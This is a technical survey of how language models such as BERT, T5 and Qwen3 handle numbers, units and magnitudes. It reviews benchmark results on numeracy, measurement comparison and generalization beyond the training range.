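T5-large's micro F1 on titles is almost twice its macro F1, which weights all eight classes equally, because the model does badly on rare magnitudes. Numbers with one to four digits make up 99% of the missing numbers in titles. If T5-large averages an F1 of about 81 on these four common classes, it averages about 8 on the four rare ones. The low scores on rare classes could be due to a shortage of examples as much as to difficulty with large numbers.

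Some of the wrong answers are quite reasonable. For a title about a nonprofit that received $10,000 from the Walmart Foundation, T5 wrote 100000. Other answers have the right number of digits but need little knowledge. In a comment that gave a share's last price as 130150 and the bid as 128000, T5 wrote 138000 for the asking price, which was 131000. It could have taken the magnitude from the other numbers in the sentence. Chen and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their networks, which gave a one-digit answer for the missing 10 in a price target cut "to 8 from" that number.

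On market comments, T5-large matches BiGRU on micro F1 but scores lower on macro F1, so T5's pretraining brought no visible benefit there. On titles, which cover more varied subjects, T5-large beats BiGRU by 10 points on micro F1.

### Training on titles and testing on comments

Pal and Baral also trained T5 on one source and tested it on the other. The last column shows the score a model would get by always answering "one digit", the most common class in both sources.

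| Trained on | Tested on | BiGRU | T5-small | T5-base | T5-large | Always "one digit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | Comments | 25.59 | 28.88 | 35.53 | 50.18 | 37.53 |
| Comments | Titles | 31.38 | 37.35 | 31.51 | 38.43 | 35.18 |

These are micro F1 scores. T5-large drops by 30 points on comments and by 43 on titles, compared with training and testing on the same source. Its macro F1 falls to 21.24 on comments and 12.32 on titles. Only T5-large trained on titles clearly beats always giving the same answer, although Pal and Baral stress that T5 beats BiGRU and conclude that it can learn robust representations of numbers from context.

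Differences in how often each class occurs explain part of the drop. Almost a quarter of the missing numbers in titles have four digits, many of them presumably years, but only 1% of those in comments do, so a model trained on comments has few four-digit examples to learn from. Similarly, a model trained on titles has almost no examples of missing numbers below 1, but 23% of the comments need one.

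NT5, a version of T5-small with extra training on numerical reasoning, scored 5 to 7 points higher than T5-small across sources but 3 to 6 points lower within one source. Pal and Baral suggest that NT5 had seen numbers in more varied contexts.

### How many legs does a bird have?

Some quantities have one correct value, and knowing the order of magnitude does not help to find it. *Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced NumerSense, a test built from such facts. The model fills the gap in 1,131 core sentences, such as "A bird usually has [MASK] legs". Lin and colleagues ranked only 12 possible answers: "no" and the words from "zero" to "ten". They also added versions with an extra adjective, such as "round" before "wheels", for a total of 3,145 sentences.

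BERT needs no probe for this test because it learned to fill gaps in pretraining. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 10,492 similar sentences from other sources. The table gives the percentage of first choices that were correct and includes later results for the largest T5 (11 billion parameters).

| Model | Core sentences | All sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.0 | 25.2 |
| BERT-large | 37.6 | 27.2 |
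| RoBERTa-large | 45.9 | 35.7 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 50.0 | 43.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 54.1 | 47.5 |
| T5-11B, not fine-tuned | 70.2 | 64.1 |
| T5-11B with generated facts | 79.2 | 72.5 |
| People, from memory | 89.7 | 88.3 |
| People, with Wikipedia | 96.3 | 93.7 |

The last column understates the effect of the adjectives because it includes the core sentences. On the altered sentences alone, BERT-large's score works out to about 21%.

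BERT's correct answers can also be accidental. Lin and colleagues put 1,000 random words into "a [x] usually has [MASK] legs". On average, BERT-large gave "four" a probability of 39% and "two" 18%. A model that favors "four" by default can be right about dogs and wrong about birds without having learned how many legs either animal has.

Fine-tuning raised the scores on the core sentences by 8 to 12 points, far less than it did for comparing number words. This is probably because comparison follows a rule that a model can learn from some numbers and apply to others, while facts such as how many wheels a bicycle has or how many legs an ant has must be learned one by one.

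Size and pretraining helped more. T5-11B scored 70% without fine-tuning on INK Lab's *NumerSense* leaderboard. The leaderboard's newest entry, from September 2021, comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2021). They had GPT-3 write up to 20 related statements for each question, put each before the question, and kept T5's most confident answer. For "penguins have [MASK] wings", a useful statement would be that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a bird.

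This added 9 points on the core sentences, while sentences retrieved from Wikipedia and a collection of general facts added only 0.2. Retrieval may have helped so little because people rarely write down that a bird has two legs. GPT-3 did worse than T5 when it answered the questions itself, so part of the difficulty is in applying a fact as well as having it.

Bian, Han and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver*, tested newer models on 100 NumerSense questions. GPT-3 got 45% right, a version trained to follow instructions got 63%, and ChatGPT got 79%. With so few questions, ChatGPT's score could easily be off by eight points, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT is better than T5-11B with generated facts, which scored 78% on the development questions.

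### Five tests of measurements

The unit can matter more than the number. A text that confuses 40 mg of a drug with 40 g is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Park, Ryu and Choi (2022), in *Do Language Models Understand Measurements?*, tested BERT and several relatives on five tasks, all in the form of a sentence with a gap:

| Task | Example | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1.59mg is ___ than 3.8g | larger, smaller |
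| Minimum or maximum | ___ value among 6mg, 2g, 9mg is 6mg | smallest, middle, largest |
| Sorting | sort 4g, 30mg, 7g in ___ order is 30mg, 4g, 7g | random, increasing, decreasing |
| Unit conversion | 3.5g and 3500mg are ___ value | same, different |
| Reference range | 85mg/dL of Glucose is ___ | normal, abnormal |

Here, "sorting" means naming the order of a list that is already arranged in the sentence, and random guessing would be correct a third of the time. This differs from the sorting task that Pal and Baral gave T5.

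Park and colleagues trained only the output layer that fills gaps, using 200,000 to 300,000 examples per task, and froze the rest of each model. The training numbers ran from 0.01 to 100. One test set used the same range, and the other used numbers from 0.001 to 1,000. Each cell below gives accuracy on the first set, then the second. BioBERT is BERT with further pretraining on biomedical articles. The untrained encoder has random weights below its output layer.

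| Task | Most common answer | Untrained encoder | BERT | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 50.1 / 50.1 | 57.7 / 51.3 | 81.4 / 77.0 | 90.1 / 88.0 |
| Minimum or maximum | 33.5 / 33.5 | 44.3 / 43.0 | 60.9 / 54.3 | 59.0 / 57.6 |
| Sorting | 33.7 / 33.9 | 33.3 / 33.7 | 54.9 / 54.5 | 77.3 / 73.0 |
| Unit conversion | 51.7 / 50.2 | 56.8 / 53.9 | 61.9 / 59.2 | 73.0 / 70.5 |
| Reference range | 58.6 / 65.9 | 62.6 / 65.0 | 77.2 / 67.5 | 87.0 / 64.2 |

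BERT beat the untrained encoder on every task, so pretraining must have helped. But on unit conversion it was only 5 points ahead, and its score of 62% was not far above what always answering "different" would get. BioBERT did much better on that task, which fits the idea that models learn units from text with many measurements. BlueBERT, which was pretrained on more biomedical text as well as hospital notes, did worse than BioBERT on all five tasks within the training range. Park and colleagues suspect that the noisy notes are the cause. On the wider range, BlueBERT did better on reference ranges (69.0% against 64.2%) but worse on the other four tasks.

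High scores on the comparison task are easier to get than they seem, because a model can often use the units alone. When one measurement is in grams and the other in milligrams, the one in grams is almost always larger, since the number in milligrams would have to be more than 1,000 times the number in grams to exceed it. A model that has learned only that a gram is bigger than a milligram therefore gets most such pairs right.

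Park and colleagues also wrote the numbers in scientific notation, as in 3.26E+01 for 32.6. With this change, BERT's accuracy fell on all five tasks, for example from 81.4% to 73.3% on comparison. The notation was unfamiliar to BERT, whereas NumBERT had been trained with its own notation throughout pretraining.

### Changing the prompt and converting the units

The scores depend heavily on wording. Park and colleagues varied the sentence around the measurements, the choice of units, and the set of possible answers. For BERT, on numbers in the training range, the effects were:

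| Task | Original | Other sentences | Only g, l, m and s, with prefixes | Synonyms as answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 81.4 | 70.2 | 90.0 | 73.1 |
| Minimum or maximum | 60.9 | 52.4 | 69.4 | 54.0 |
| Sorting | 54.9 | 51.8 | 67.1 | 54.0 |
| Unit conversion | 61.9 | 56.1 | 67.2 | 56.6 |
| Reference range | 77.2 | 66.4 | – | 40.3 |

Common units made every task easier, so some of BERT's errors come from unfamiliar units such as IU/l (international units per litre). The 40.3% score for reference ranges is harder to interpret because "normal", "regular" and "safe" were now all possible answers. On the wider number range, the score fell to 13.7%. Always answering "normal" would have scored far higher before the synonyms were added, so some answers were probably marked wrong even though they were synonyms of the right word.

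Units follow fixed rules, so a program can also convert them before the text reaches the model. Park and colleagues did this by removing the prefixes, so that 2.5mg became 0.0025g. BERT's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 88.3% on comparison and from 54.9% to 77.5% on sorting, but barely changed on finding the minimum or maximum. The untrained encoder's comparison score rose from 57.7% to 78.8%, close to BERT's score with the original units. Much of the difficulty of the comparison task therefore comes from converting units, and once that is done, the output layer can answer most comparisons correctly even with a random network.

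Converting the units lowered BERT's score on reference ranges from 77.2% to 69.6%. Doctors measure glucose in mg/dL, for example, and a model that has learned which values go with that unit cannot easily use them when the unit changes.

### The scale embedding

Park and colleagues suspected that the models had trouble identifying which tokens belonged to a number and what place each one held, so they added another vector to each token's embedding, as BERT already does for position. A program indexes the pieces of each number from right to left as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives all other tokens index 0. If BERT splits 799 mg into 79, 9 and mg, the indices are 2, 1 and 0. Each index has its own learned vector, called a scale embedding. Training changed only these vectors and the output layer.

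| Task | BERT | BERT with scale embedding | BioBERT with scale embedding | Untrained encoder with scale embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 81.4 / 77.0 | 95.9 / 89.0 | 98.4 / 93.2 | 70.2 / 60.3 |
| Minimum or maximum | 60.9 / 54.3 | 79.8 / 75.6 | 85.9 / 83.0 | 45.5 / 44.1 |
| Sorting | 54.9 / 54.5 | 91.7 / 90.9 | 94.0 / 93.0 | 33.2 / 33.8 |
| Unit conversion | 61.9 / 59.2 | 87.9 / 80.2 | 90.1 / 85.7 | 60.3 / 56.1 |
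| Reference range | 77.2 / 67.5 | 95.3 / 62.6 | 98.4 / 61.9 | 69.0 / 66.3 |

With the new vectors, BERT's sorting score rises from 54.9% to 91.7%, and the gain is just as large on the wider number range. Unit conversion improves by 26 points, although the vectors contain no information about units. The untrained encoder gains little except on comparison, so the vectors alone can't explain BERT's results. BERT's frozen layers must already have been able to do most of the computation the tasks require, given a suitable input.

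It is less certain that marking each piece's place in the number caused the improvement. Training adjusts the new vectors by passing the error back through the whole frozen network, so they can change every hidden state in whatever way suits the task. Park and colleagues did not test one learned vector shared by all the pieces of a number, which would have marked the numbers without giving the places. The index also counts pieces rather than digits, so it gives only a rough idea of a number's size.

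On reference ranges, BERT's accuracy rises to 95.3% within the training range but falls to 62.6% on the wider range, below the 65.9% from always answering "normal". BERT probably learned each substance's limits from the 201,000 training examples, but this did not carry over to other numbers.

### Units and estimates in newer models

Current models still find some comparisons of measurements hard when they answer at once. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They measured how close two quantities are by

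margin = log(r₁s₁) − log(r₂s₂),

where r is the number and s is the size of its unit. In metres, this is log(1.1) − log(1.2), or about −0.04, and the minus sign means that the second quantity is larger. Accuracy was high for large margins and dropped sharply near zero. It also tended to be lower when one unit was metric and the other imperial.

If a model first converted both quantities to the same unit, its preference should depend on the converted values, and it should not matter that 110 is a larger number than 1.2. Sasaki and colleagues tested this by fitting simple linear models to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B prefers one answer. The table gives their R² for metric lengths.

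| Information given to the linear model | All pairs | Pairs with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities in the same unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Which number is larger, and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

For close pairs the margin hardly varies, so it could not have predicted much. However, two yes-or-no facts account for 76% of the variation in Qwen's preference. Some of this variation may be unrelated to size, because the preference is an average probability over the tokens of each answer, and that average may be higher for "110 cm" than for "1.2 m" simply because of how they are written.

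Sasaki and colleagues therefore also intervened in Qwen's hidden states. They found the parts that correspond to the difference between the numbers and to the difference between the units, and replaced them with the same parts from other comparisons. This changed Qwen's answer as predicted more often than replacing the parts that correspond to the two converted quantities. Replacing the parts for the converted quantities still worked better than chance, so the hidden states also contain some trace of those quantities.

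The same difficulty arises with facts that a model knows in one unit only. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models for food prices, distances between cities and countries' GDP per capita in various units and currencies. They scored the answers by

score = 100 × (1 − average relative error),

with each error capped at 100%. For food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 when asked for the price per kilogram and 29 when asked for the price per pound. A model that forgot to convert would give a price about 120% too high and score zero on that question. For distances, switching from kilometres to miles cost the same model only 4 points.

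Asking in the local language did not solve the problem. In Turkish, Llama scored 57 points lower on GDP in lira than on GDP in dollars. Most of the loss disappeared when the largest models reasoned step by step, recalling the value in its usual unit and then converting it. Bui and colleagues estimate that this reasoning can raise the cost of an answer by up to 300%. The models can thus convert units when they write out the steps but often fail when they must answer directly, which fits the pattern in Qwen's hidden states.

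Zhang and colleagues judged BERT on a whole spread of values. In a comparable test, newer models give a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) ran this test with a set of estimation questions called FermiEval and found that the models' ranges were too narrow, containing the true value less often than the stated probability.

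## Numbers outside the training range

Most of the scores so far come from numbers inside the training range, where a model can do well without having learned a rule. A person comparing 183 and 167 starts from the left, finds that the hundreds are equal, and sees that 8 tens are more than 6. The same procedure works for 18,300 and 16,700. A model trained on numbers up to 150 could instead learn roughly where each one belongs in the order. It would then do well on an unseen number such as 71, which lies between training numbers, but would have no basis for placing 183. Testing a model on larger numbers should therefore show whether it has learned a rule or only fitted its training range.

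A failure can have other causes, though. Larger numbers may contain tokens that the model or the probe never trained on. They are also often longer, which puts their digits in unfamiliar positions. And a probe or output layer may be unable to give answers beyond those it learned, even if the vectors contain the right information.

### Probes on frozen vectors

Wallace and colleagues trained decoding probes on 80% of the integers from −500 to 500, then tested them on numbers from −2,000 to 2,000. The probes were accurate inside the training range and failed outside it for all six kinds of vectors they plotted. With BERT's vectors, the output for large numbers usually stayed near the highest training value, so 1,500 would come out as roughly 500. With word2vec's vectors, the output fell almost steadily as the numbers rose.

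Researchers also trained probes to find the largest of five numbers between 0 and 150, then tested them on numbers from three ranges just above 150. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

| Vectors | 151–160 | 151–180 | 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character LSTM, trained with the probe | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Character network, trained with the probe | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| NAQANet without GloVe | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
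| ELMo | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| NAQANet | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| GloVe | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Random | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| BERT | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Word2vec | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

BERT scored 0.95 on unseen numbers from 0 to 99, but outside the training range it beat chance only on the nearest of the three ranges. Its scores on the other two were below 0.20. Random vectors also scored as low as 0.15, so BERT's low scores were probably due to chance.

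Number length can't explain this drop, because a third of the training numbers (100 to 150) already have three digits. Unfamiliar tokens alone can't explain it either, because the test numbers from 0 to 99 were just as new to their probe. Those numbers, however, had training numbers on both sides. The probe on BERT's vectors had apparently learned a fit that worked only within its training range.

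The character LSTM stayed above 0.8 on all three ranges. It processes 183 as the digits 1, 8 and 3, so it can use what it learned from training numbers such as 83, which also has an 8 in the tens place. A probe given a single vector for the whole of 183 can't do this. NAQANet, the question-answering model that prompted the study, joins GloVe vectors to the output of a character network, and removing the GloVe vectors nearly doubled its score on the widest range. However, the largest test number is only a third larger than the largest training number, so the LSTM's scores don't show that it had learned a rule for numbers of any size.

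### Larger numbers in a reading test

Wallace and colleagues had first noticed the problem in NAQANet's answers to DROP questions. They either added the same random integer to every number in a passage or multiplied every number by it. Both changes keep the numbers in the same order, so the same player still kicked the longest field goal, and a model that compares numbers by a rule should score as well as before. In a separate test, they replaced digits with number words. The table gives F1 on superlative questions, which ask for things like the longest or largest.

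| Change to the passage | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Add 1 to 20 | 64.1 |
| Add 21 to 100 | 40.4 |
| Multiply by 2 to 10 | 39.3 |
| Multiply by 11 to 100 | 32.0 |
| Write numbers from 0 to 20 as words | 63.8 |
| Write numbers from 21 to 100 as words | 46.1 |

In the last row, F1 fell by 22 points when numbers were written as words, even though "seventy-five" has the same value as 75. DROP mostly uses words for small numbers, so NAQANet's training data contained few examples like "seventy-five". An unfamiliar form can therefore cause a large drop by itself, and it may also cause some of the loss on larger numbers.

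For each superlative or comparative question, Wallace and colleagues added to the training data one copy of the passage with its numbers multiplied by 1 to 10 and then increased by 0 to 20. They tested the model on passages whose numbers were multiplied by 11 to 20 and then increased by 21 to 40. The added copies raised F1 for superlative questions from 32.2 to 62.4 on these altered test passages and from 67.7 to 70.9 on the original ones.

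This is weak evidence for a rule, because the altered training numbers cover much of the test range. A 50-yard field goal could become as much as 520 yards in training, and a 20-yard one became 241 to 440 yards in the test. Wallace and colleagues describe the method as turning extrapolation into interpolation.

F1 on comparative questions, many of which ask which of two things is larger, fell only from 76.4 to 73.0 even without the altered training passages. Two numbers may be easier to tell apart than several, or the model may have answered some of these questions from the wording alone.

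*Have You Seen That Number?* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested models built on BERT and RoBERTa by multiplying counts, quantities and sums of money by 100 in the passages, questions and answers. GenBERT's F1 fell from 72.3 to 45.1, and the F1 of NumNet+, which uses RoBERTa, fell from 84.4 to 58.8. Writing each digit together with its place value raised GenBERT's F1 on the altered data to 64.0.

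Kim and colleagues also tested adding 10 or 100 to the numbers, but those results are less reliable. If a passage gives 30 and 20 yards and the question asks for the difference, adding 10 to both numbers leaves the answer at 10. Kim and colleagues describe adding the constant to the answer as well, which would make the expected answer 20, so a model that correctly answered 10 would be marked wrong.

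### T5 after fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models also lose accuracy on numbers outside the training range. Pal and Baral trained T5 to convert number words below 10,000 to digits and then tested it on larger numbers. When the digits were split into separate tokens, accuracy fell from 100% to 10.05% for T5-large and from 69.67% to 39.35% for T5-small. The larger numbers involved new combinations of words, such as "twelve thousand", and answers with more than four digits. Unfamiliar tokens cannot explain the drop, because the answers use only ten digits and every number word appeared in training.

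Outside the range, the weakest in-range model did better than the strongest, and Nogueira and colleagues found something similar with addition. They trained T5 on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested it on 60-digit numbers. The model with 220 million parameters got 86% right, while the one with 770 million got 44%. During training, accuracy on the longer numbers started to fall at some point, even though in-range accuracy reached 100%. Accuracy on the longer numbers also varied by 20 to 40 percentage points depending on the random seed for the training data.

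Validation data within the training range can't show which version of a model will do best on larger numbers. T5-large may have fitted the four-digit limit in its training data, but with only three runs per model, some of its deficit on larger numbers could also be due to chance.

T5-large's best score for finding the maximum of a list outside the training range was 84.9%, not far below the 87% to 100% it reached for minima and maxima inside the range. Its best score for sorting ten numbers in ascending order fell much further, from 74.6% inside the range to 12.6% outside. As before, exact match exaggerates the difference. If sorting ten numbers takes nine independent decisions, these scores correspond to 97% accuracy per decision inside the range and 79% outside (0.126^(1/9)).

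T5 also has to copy numbers longer than any it wrote in training, and it can miscopy them. The out-of-range scores therefore depend on both comparing and copying, and the 84.9% score suggests that much of T5's ability to compare numbers extends beyond the training range.

### Does a wider training range help?

Pal and Baral's list tests seem to favor training on a wider range, but they change several things at once. The out-of-range lists ran up to 100,000 whatever the training range was:

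| Training range | Longest training number | Longest test number | Extra digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 2 digits | 5 digits | 3 |
| 0–999 | 3 digits | 5 digits | 2 |
| 0–9,999 | 4 digits | 5 digits | 1 |

A model trained on numbers below 10,000 has seen more numbers and more tokens than one trained on numbers below 100, and the test numbers are closer to its training range. Any of these differences could raise its score. A fairer comparison would test both models equally far outside their training ranges, for example by using five-digit numbers for the first and three-digit numbers for the second.

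The addition experiments of Nogueira and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They wrote a power of ten next to each digit and varied both the training length and the test length:

| Trained on up to | Tested on | Extra digits | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 digits | 20 digits | 5 | 0% for models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters |
| 30 digits | 60 digits | 30 | 20–50% for 770 million |
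| 50 digits | 60 digits | 10 | 86% for 220 million, 44% for 770 million, 99% for 3 billion |

Training on numbers of up to 30 digits gave better results than training on up to 15, even though the jump to the test lengths was six times as large. So a wider training range helps, at least for addition, and not only because it leaves a smaller jump. Adding more examples from the same range did not help. The model trained on up to 30 digits scored between 20% and 50% whether it had 100,000 examples or 10 million. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) also found that training on a wider range of lengths improved results on longer numbers.

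A theorem from October 2026 suggests why the length of training examples can matter more than their number. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) studied simplified transformers that round every result and have no information about position. For models of a given size, they calculated a length C such that any two models that agree on all strings up to length C also agree on all longer ones. If training strings are shorter than C, a wrong rule may fit every one of them.

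For N random training strings of up to K symbols, drawn from an alphabet of s symbols, they proved that

error on longer strings ≤ constant / (N × a(K)),

where a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent tries, each with a chance of 1/s. Take two symbols and C = 10. With K = 10, all ten tries have to succeed, so a(K) is 1/1,024. With K = 20, it is 0.59. Doubling the length thus lowers this limit on the error as much as using 600 times as many strings. In their experiments, too, a few long strings could beat many short ones with the same total number of tokens.

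For real transformers, there may be no way to work out in advance how long the training examples must be for the model to handle longer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that no program can calculate a sufficient training length for transformers in general, even those with two layers. With fixed precision, there is a limit on the length needed, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the rule. Both results assume a learner that fits its examples perfectly, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

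### Longer numbers without new digits

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proves that some simple transformers maintain their performance on longer inputs when shorter training inputs can reproduce the network's internal behavior on the longer ones. Sums of two-digit numbers do not meet this condition well, because the largest is 99 + 99 = 198, so the hundreds digit of an answer is never more than 1.

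In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a tiny GPT-style network from random weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. These sums contain every combination of two digits and a carry. The network got 92% right. Shintani also tested it on the same sums with one more leading zero in each number, as in 049+007=0056, which introduced new positions but no new digits or values. It got 0.08% of these right.

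Training on both layouts raised the score on the longer one to 44% but lowered the score on the original to 59%. The score on real three-digit sums, such as 241 + 320, stayed at zero. In the training data, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens produce a carry and 0 if they don't. The network had learned to use that position as a carry signal, which worked for every training example but failed on almost everything else. Training on examples aimed at this error raised accuracy to only 3% to 5%, because the network now often got the upper digits right but attached the wrong lower ones. A two-layer version with further targeted training reached 72% to 75%.

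Shintani's basic network had a separate learned vector for each position, as BERT does. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) points out that such a network has to learn the rules of addition again for every position. After training on numbers of up to five digits, networks with these vectors failed on longer numbers, while networks that encode the distance between tokens got 21.3% of 20-digit sums right. T5 also encodes distance, so this is evidently not enough alone.

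Giving the network each digit's position works much better. *Position as Probability* (2025) reports that McLeish and colleagues (2024) reached 97.9% on 100-digit sums this way after training on 20 digits. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary transformers without such help still have trouble with longer sums, even in binary. Unfamiliar digits can't be the cause there, since binary numbers use only 0 and 1.

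A network may also fail on longer numbers more because it has had little training on long inputs than because it hasn't learned the rule. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks trained only on addition struggled to add numbers longer than those in training. When they were also trained on longer examples of a related task, they could add longer numbers, often up to the length used in that task.

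### Answers beyond the training range

Some probes cannot give the right answer outside their range, however well the vectors encode numbers. A classifier with one output for each training number cannot output 71 if 71 was not in the training set. The sinusoidal probe of Kadlčík and colleagues can output numbers it was not trained on, but only up to 999, where its table ends. Its near-perfect scores therefore don't measure performance on larger numbers.

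The decoding probes of Wallace and colleagues have no such limit, since their output can be any value. They can still go wrong with perfectly ordered vectors. Suppose a number's position in the vector space depends on its logarithm, and a probe trained up to 500 continues in a straight line from there. For 2,000 it would give

500 + 500 × ln(2,000/500) ≈ 1,193.

The probe on BERT's vectors did worse than this, as its output stayed near 500, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

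Outside the training range, both character networks failed at decoding but still found the largest number in most lists. Decoding requires an output larger than any in training, whereas the answer in the list task is always one of the same five positions. This suggests that a network can fail to output the right number even when it still distinguishes larger numbers from smaller ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the decoding test went up to four times the largest training number and included four-digit numbers.

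Nogueira and colleagues found that T5 models can skip powers of ten when adding numbers longer than those they were trained on. When a model trained on up to 30 digits added 60-digit numbers, it started its answer at 10⁶⁰ and correctly wrote every power of ten down to 10³⁸. It then jumped to 10²⁷, which was within its training range, and continued without a gap to the last digit. Models of other sizes, trained on other lengths, skipped powers in the same way.

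## What the gap between frozen and fine-tuned scores means

With frozen weights, the models that Johnson and colleagues tested picked the larger of two number words 50% to 77% of the time. After fine-tuning, they passed 99% in nearly every version of the task. The same change of procedure moved BERT-base by less than seven points on ordinary language tasks, so the gap needs an explanation of its own. There are four candidates:

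- The pretrained vectors did not contain the sizes of the numbers, and fine-tuning taught them.
- The vectors contained the sizes, but the probe or output layer could not extract them.
- The test read the wrong vector. BERT's summary token, for example, is not a meaningful summary before fine-tuning, and the sizes may have been in the vectors of the number words themselves.
- Fine-tuning memorised the numbers in the training data, and the test used the same numbers again.

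Each predicts something different when the experiment changes:

| Explanation | An untrained copy, fine-tuned on the same examples | A better probe, or a different vector, on the frozen model | The fine-tuned model on numbers absent from its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Learns about as fast as the pretrained model | Still scores low | Scores high if it learned a rule |
| Weak readout | Learns much more slowly | A better probe scores high on the same vector | Scores high |
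| Wrong vector | Learns much more slowly | The same probe scores high on another vector | Scores high |
| Memorised numbers | Learns about as fast | Still scores low | Drops to chance |

More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a frozen model might encode the order of "one" to "nine" but not how these words combine with "hundred", so fine-tuning would only have to teach how they combine.

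### Thirty thousand pairs from a thousand numbers

Johnson and colleagues drew random pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 and then divided the pairs into training, validation and test sets. The 30,000 training pairs have 60,000 places to fill, so each of the 1,000 numbers appears in about 60 pairs. The chance that a given number appears in none of them is

(1 − 2/1,000)^30,000 ≈ e^−60,

or about one in 10²⁶. The test pairs are mostly new, since the training set covers only about 6% of the 499,500 possible pairs, but the numbers in them are not. The appendix says that no two pairs use the same number, which can't be meant literally, because 1,000 numbers make only 500 such pairs.

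A model could exploit this without learning what any word means. Suppose it treats each number phrase as an arbitrary label and remembers only how often that label was the larger of the two. The number 700 is larger than about 70% of its 60 partners, so this record gives its rank with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60), or about 59 places out of 1,000. For a new pair, the model picks the number with the better record. The share of wrong answers is then roughly

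√(2/π) × √(2/60) × π/8 ≈ 0.057.

The first factor turns a standard deviation into an average error, the second comes from comparing two records of 60 pairs each, and π/8 is the average of √(p(1 − p)) over all ranks p. This crude method would get about 94% of new pairs right.

A model could do better if it also tracked which partners each number exceeded. If it had the partners' ranks exactly right, it could place each number between its nearest partner below and its nearest partner above, which are about 17 places away on average, and would get nearly 99% right. The fine-tuned models scored slightly higher, so they probably learned something about the words too, but memorised ranks could account for most of their success.

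The probes on the frozen models were trained on the same pairs, so they had the same opportunity to memorise them. But a probe has far fewer weights than a whole network and can't change the vectors it receives, so part of the gap may reflect the fine-tuned models' greater capacity to memorise.

Splitting the data by number removes this problem. One could set aside 200 of the 1,000 numbers before forming any pairs, train on pairs of the other 800, and test on pairs of the 200. A model that relied on each number's record would then score 50%, because it would have no record for any test number. Wallace and colleagues split their numbers this way for frozen probes, and Pal and Baral did so when they fine-tuned T5 to convert words to digits. T5-large got all 2,997 unseen numbers right, so it can't have memorised them.

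However, a split by number does not show whether a model learned a rule in pretraining or from the training numbers. The 800 training numbers would contain every English number word many times, so even a model that had learned nothing about numbers in pretraining may be able to learn from them how the words combine.

### Fine-tuning an untrained copy

Researchers can test how much a network can learn from the training examples alone by fine-tuning a copy that starts from random weights. Johnson and colleagues report no such test, but Nogueira and colleagues ran one for addition with T5.

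With 1,000 training examples, only the pretrained model learned to add, even in base 19. But when Nogueira and colleagues trained it and a copy without pretraining on an unlimited supply of new examples, with sums of up to 60 digits, both reached 100%. The pretrained version needed about a tenth as many examples, at both 220 million and 3 billion parameters.

A high score after fine-tuning on many examples is therefore weak evidence about pretraining. The number of examples needed is more informative, but it doesn't show that the pretrained vectors contained the sizes of numbers. Pretraining could also have helped by teaching T5 to copy tokens or match up parts of a text, which are both useful for adding long numbers in any base.

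*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a decoder with a billion parameters, on sums of four numbers and tracked the order in which it learned the digits of the answer. Before fine-tuning, the model got 0% of the sums right. During fine-tuning, it learned the digits in the higher places first, the opposite of how people are taught to add. Small networks trained from random weights learned the digits in the same order, which suggests that the pretrained model was learning the task rather than uncovering a skill it already had.

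When Park and colleagues kept the layers frozen, their scale embedding helped BERT far more than it helped an untrained encoder, so pretraining mattered in that setting.

### How many examples a frozen model needs

Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, designed their tests to separate what a model learned in pretraining from what it learns from the task. One of their eight tasks gives the ages of two people and leaves a gap for "younger" or "older". They tested it in three stages:

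1. Let the pretrained model fill the gap without any training, and check which of the two words it gives the higher probability.
2. Keep the vectors frozen and train only the small network that turns the vector at the gap into a word, using between 62 and 4,000 examples.
3. Repeat the training with almost all the language removed, so that the input is just "24 ___ 55" and the possible answers are the nonsense words "blah" and "ya".

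If the vector at the blank already contains the answer, a few examples should be enough for the model to learn the task. If removing the language from the input makes no difference to the score, the model is learning the task from the examples rather than using what it learned from text.

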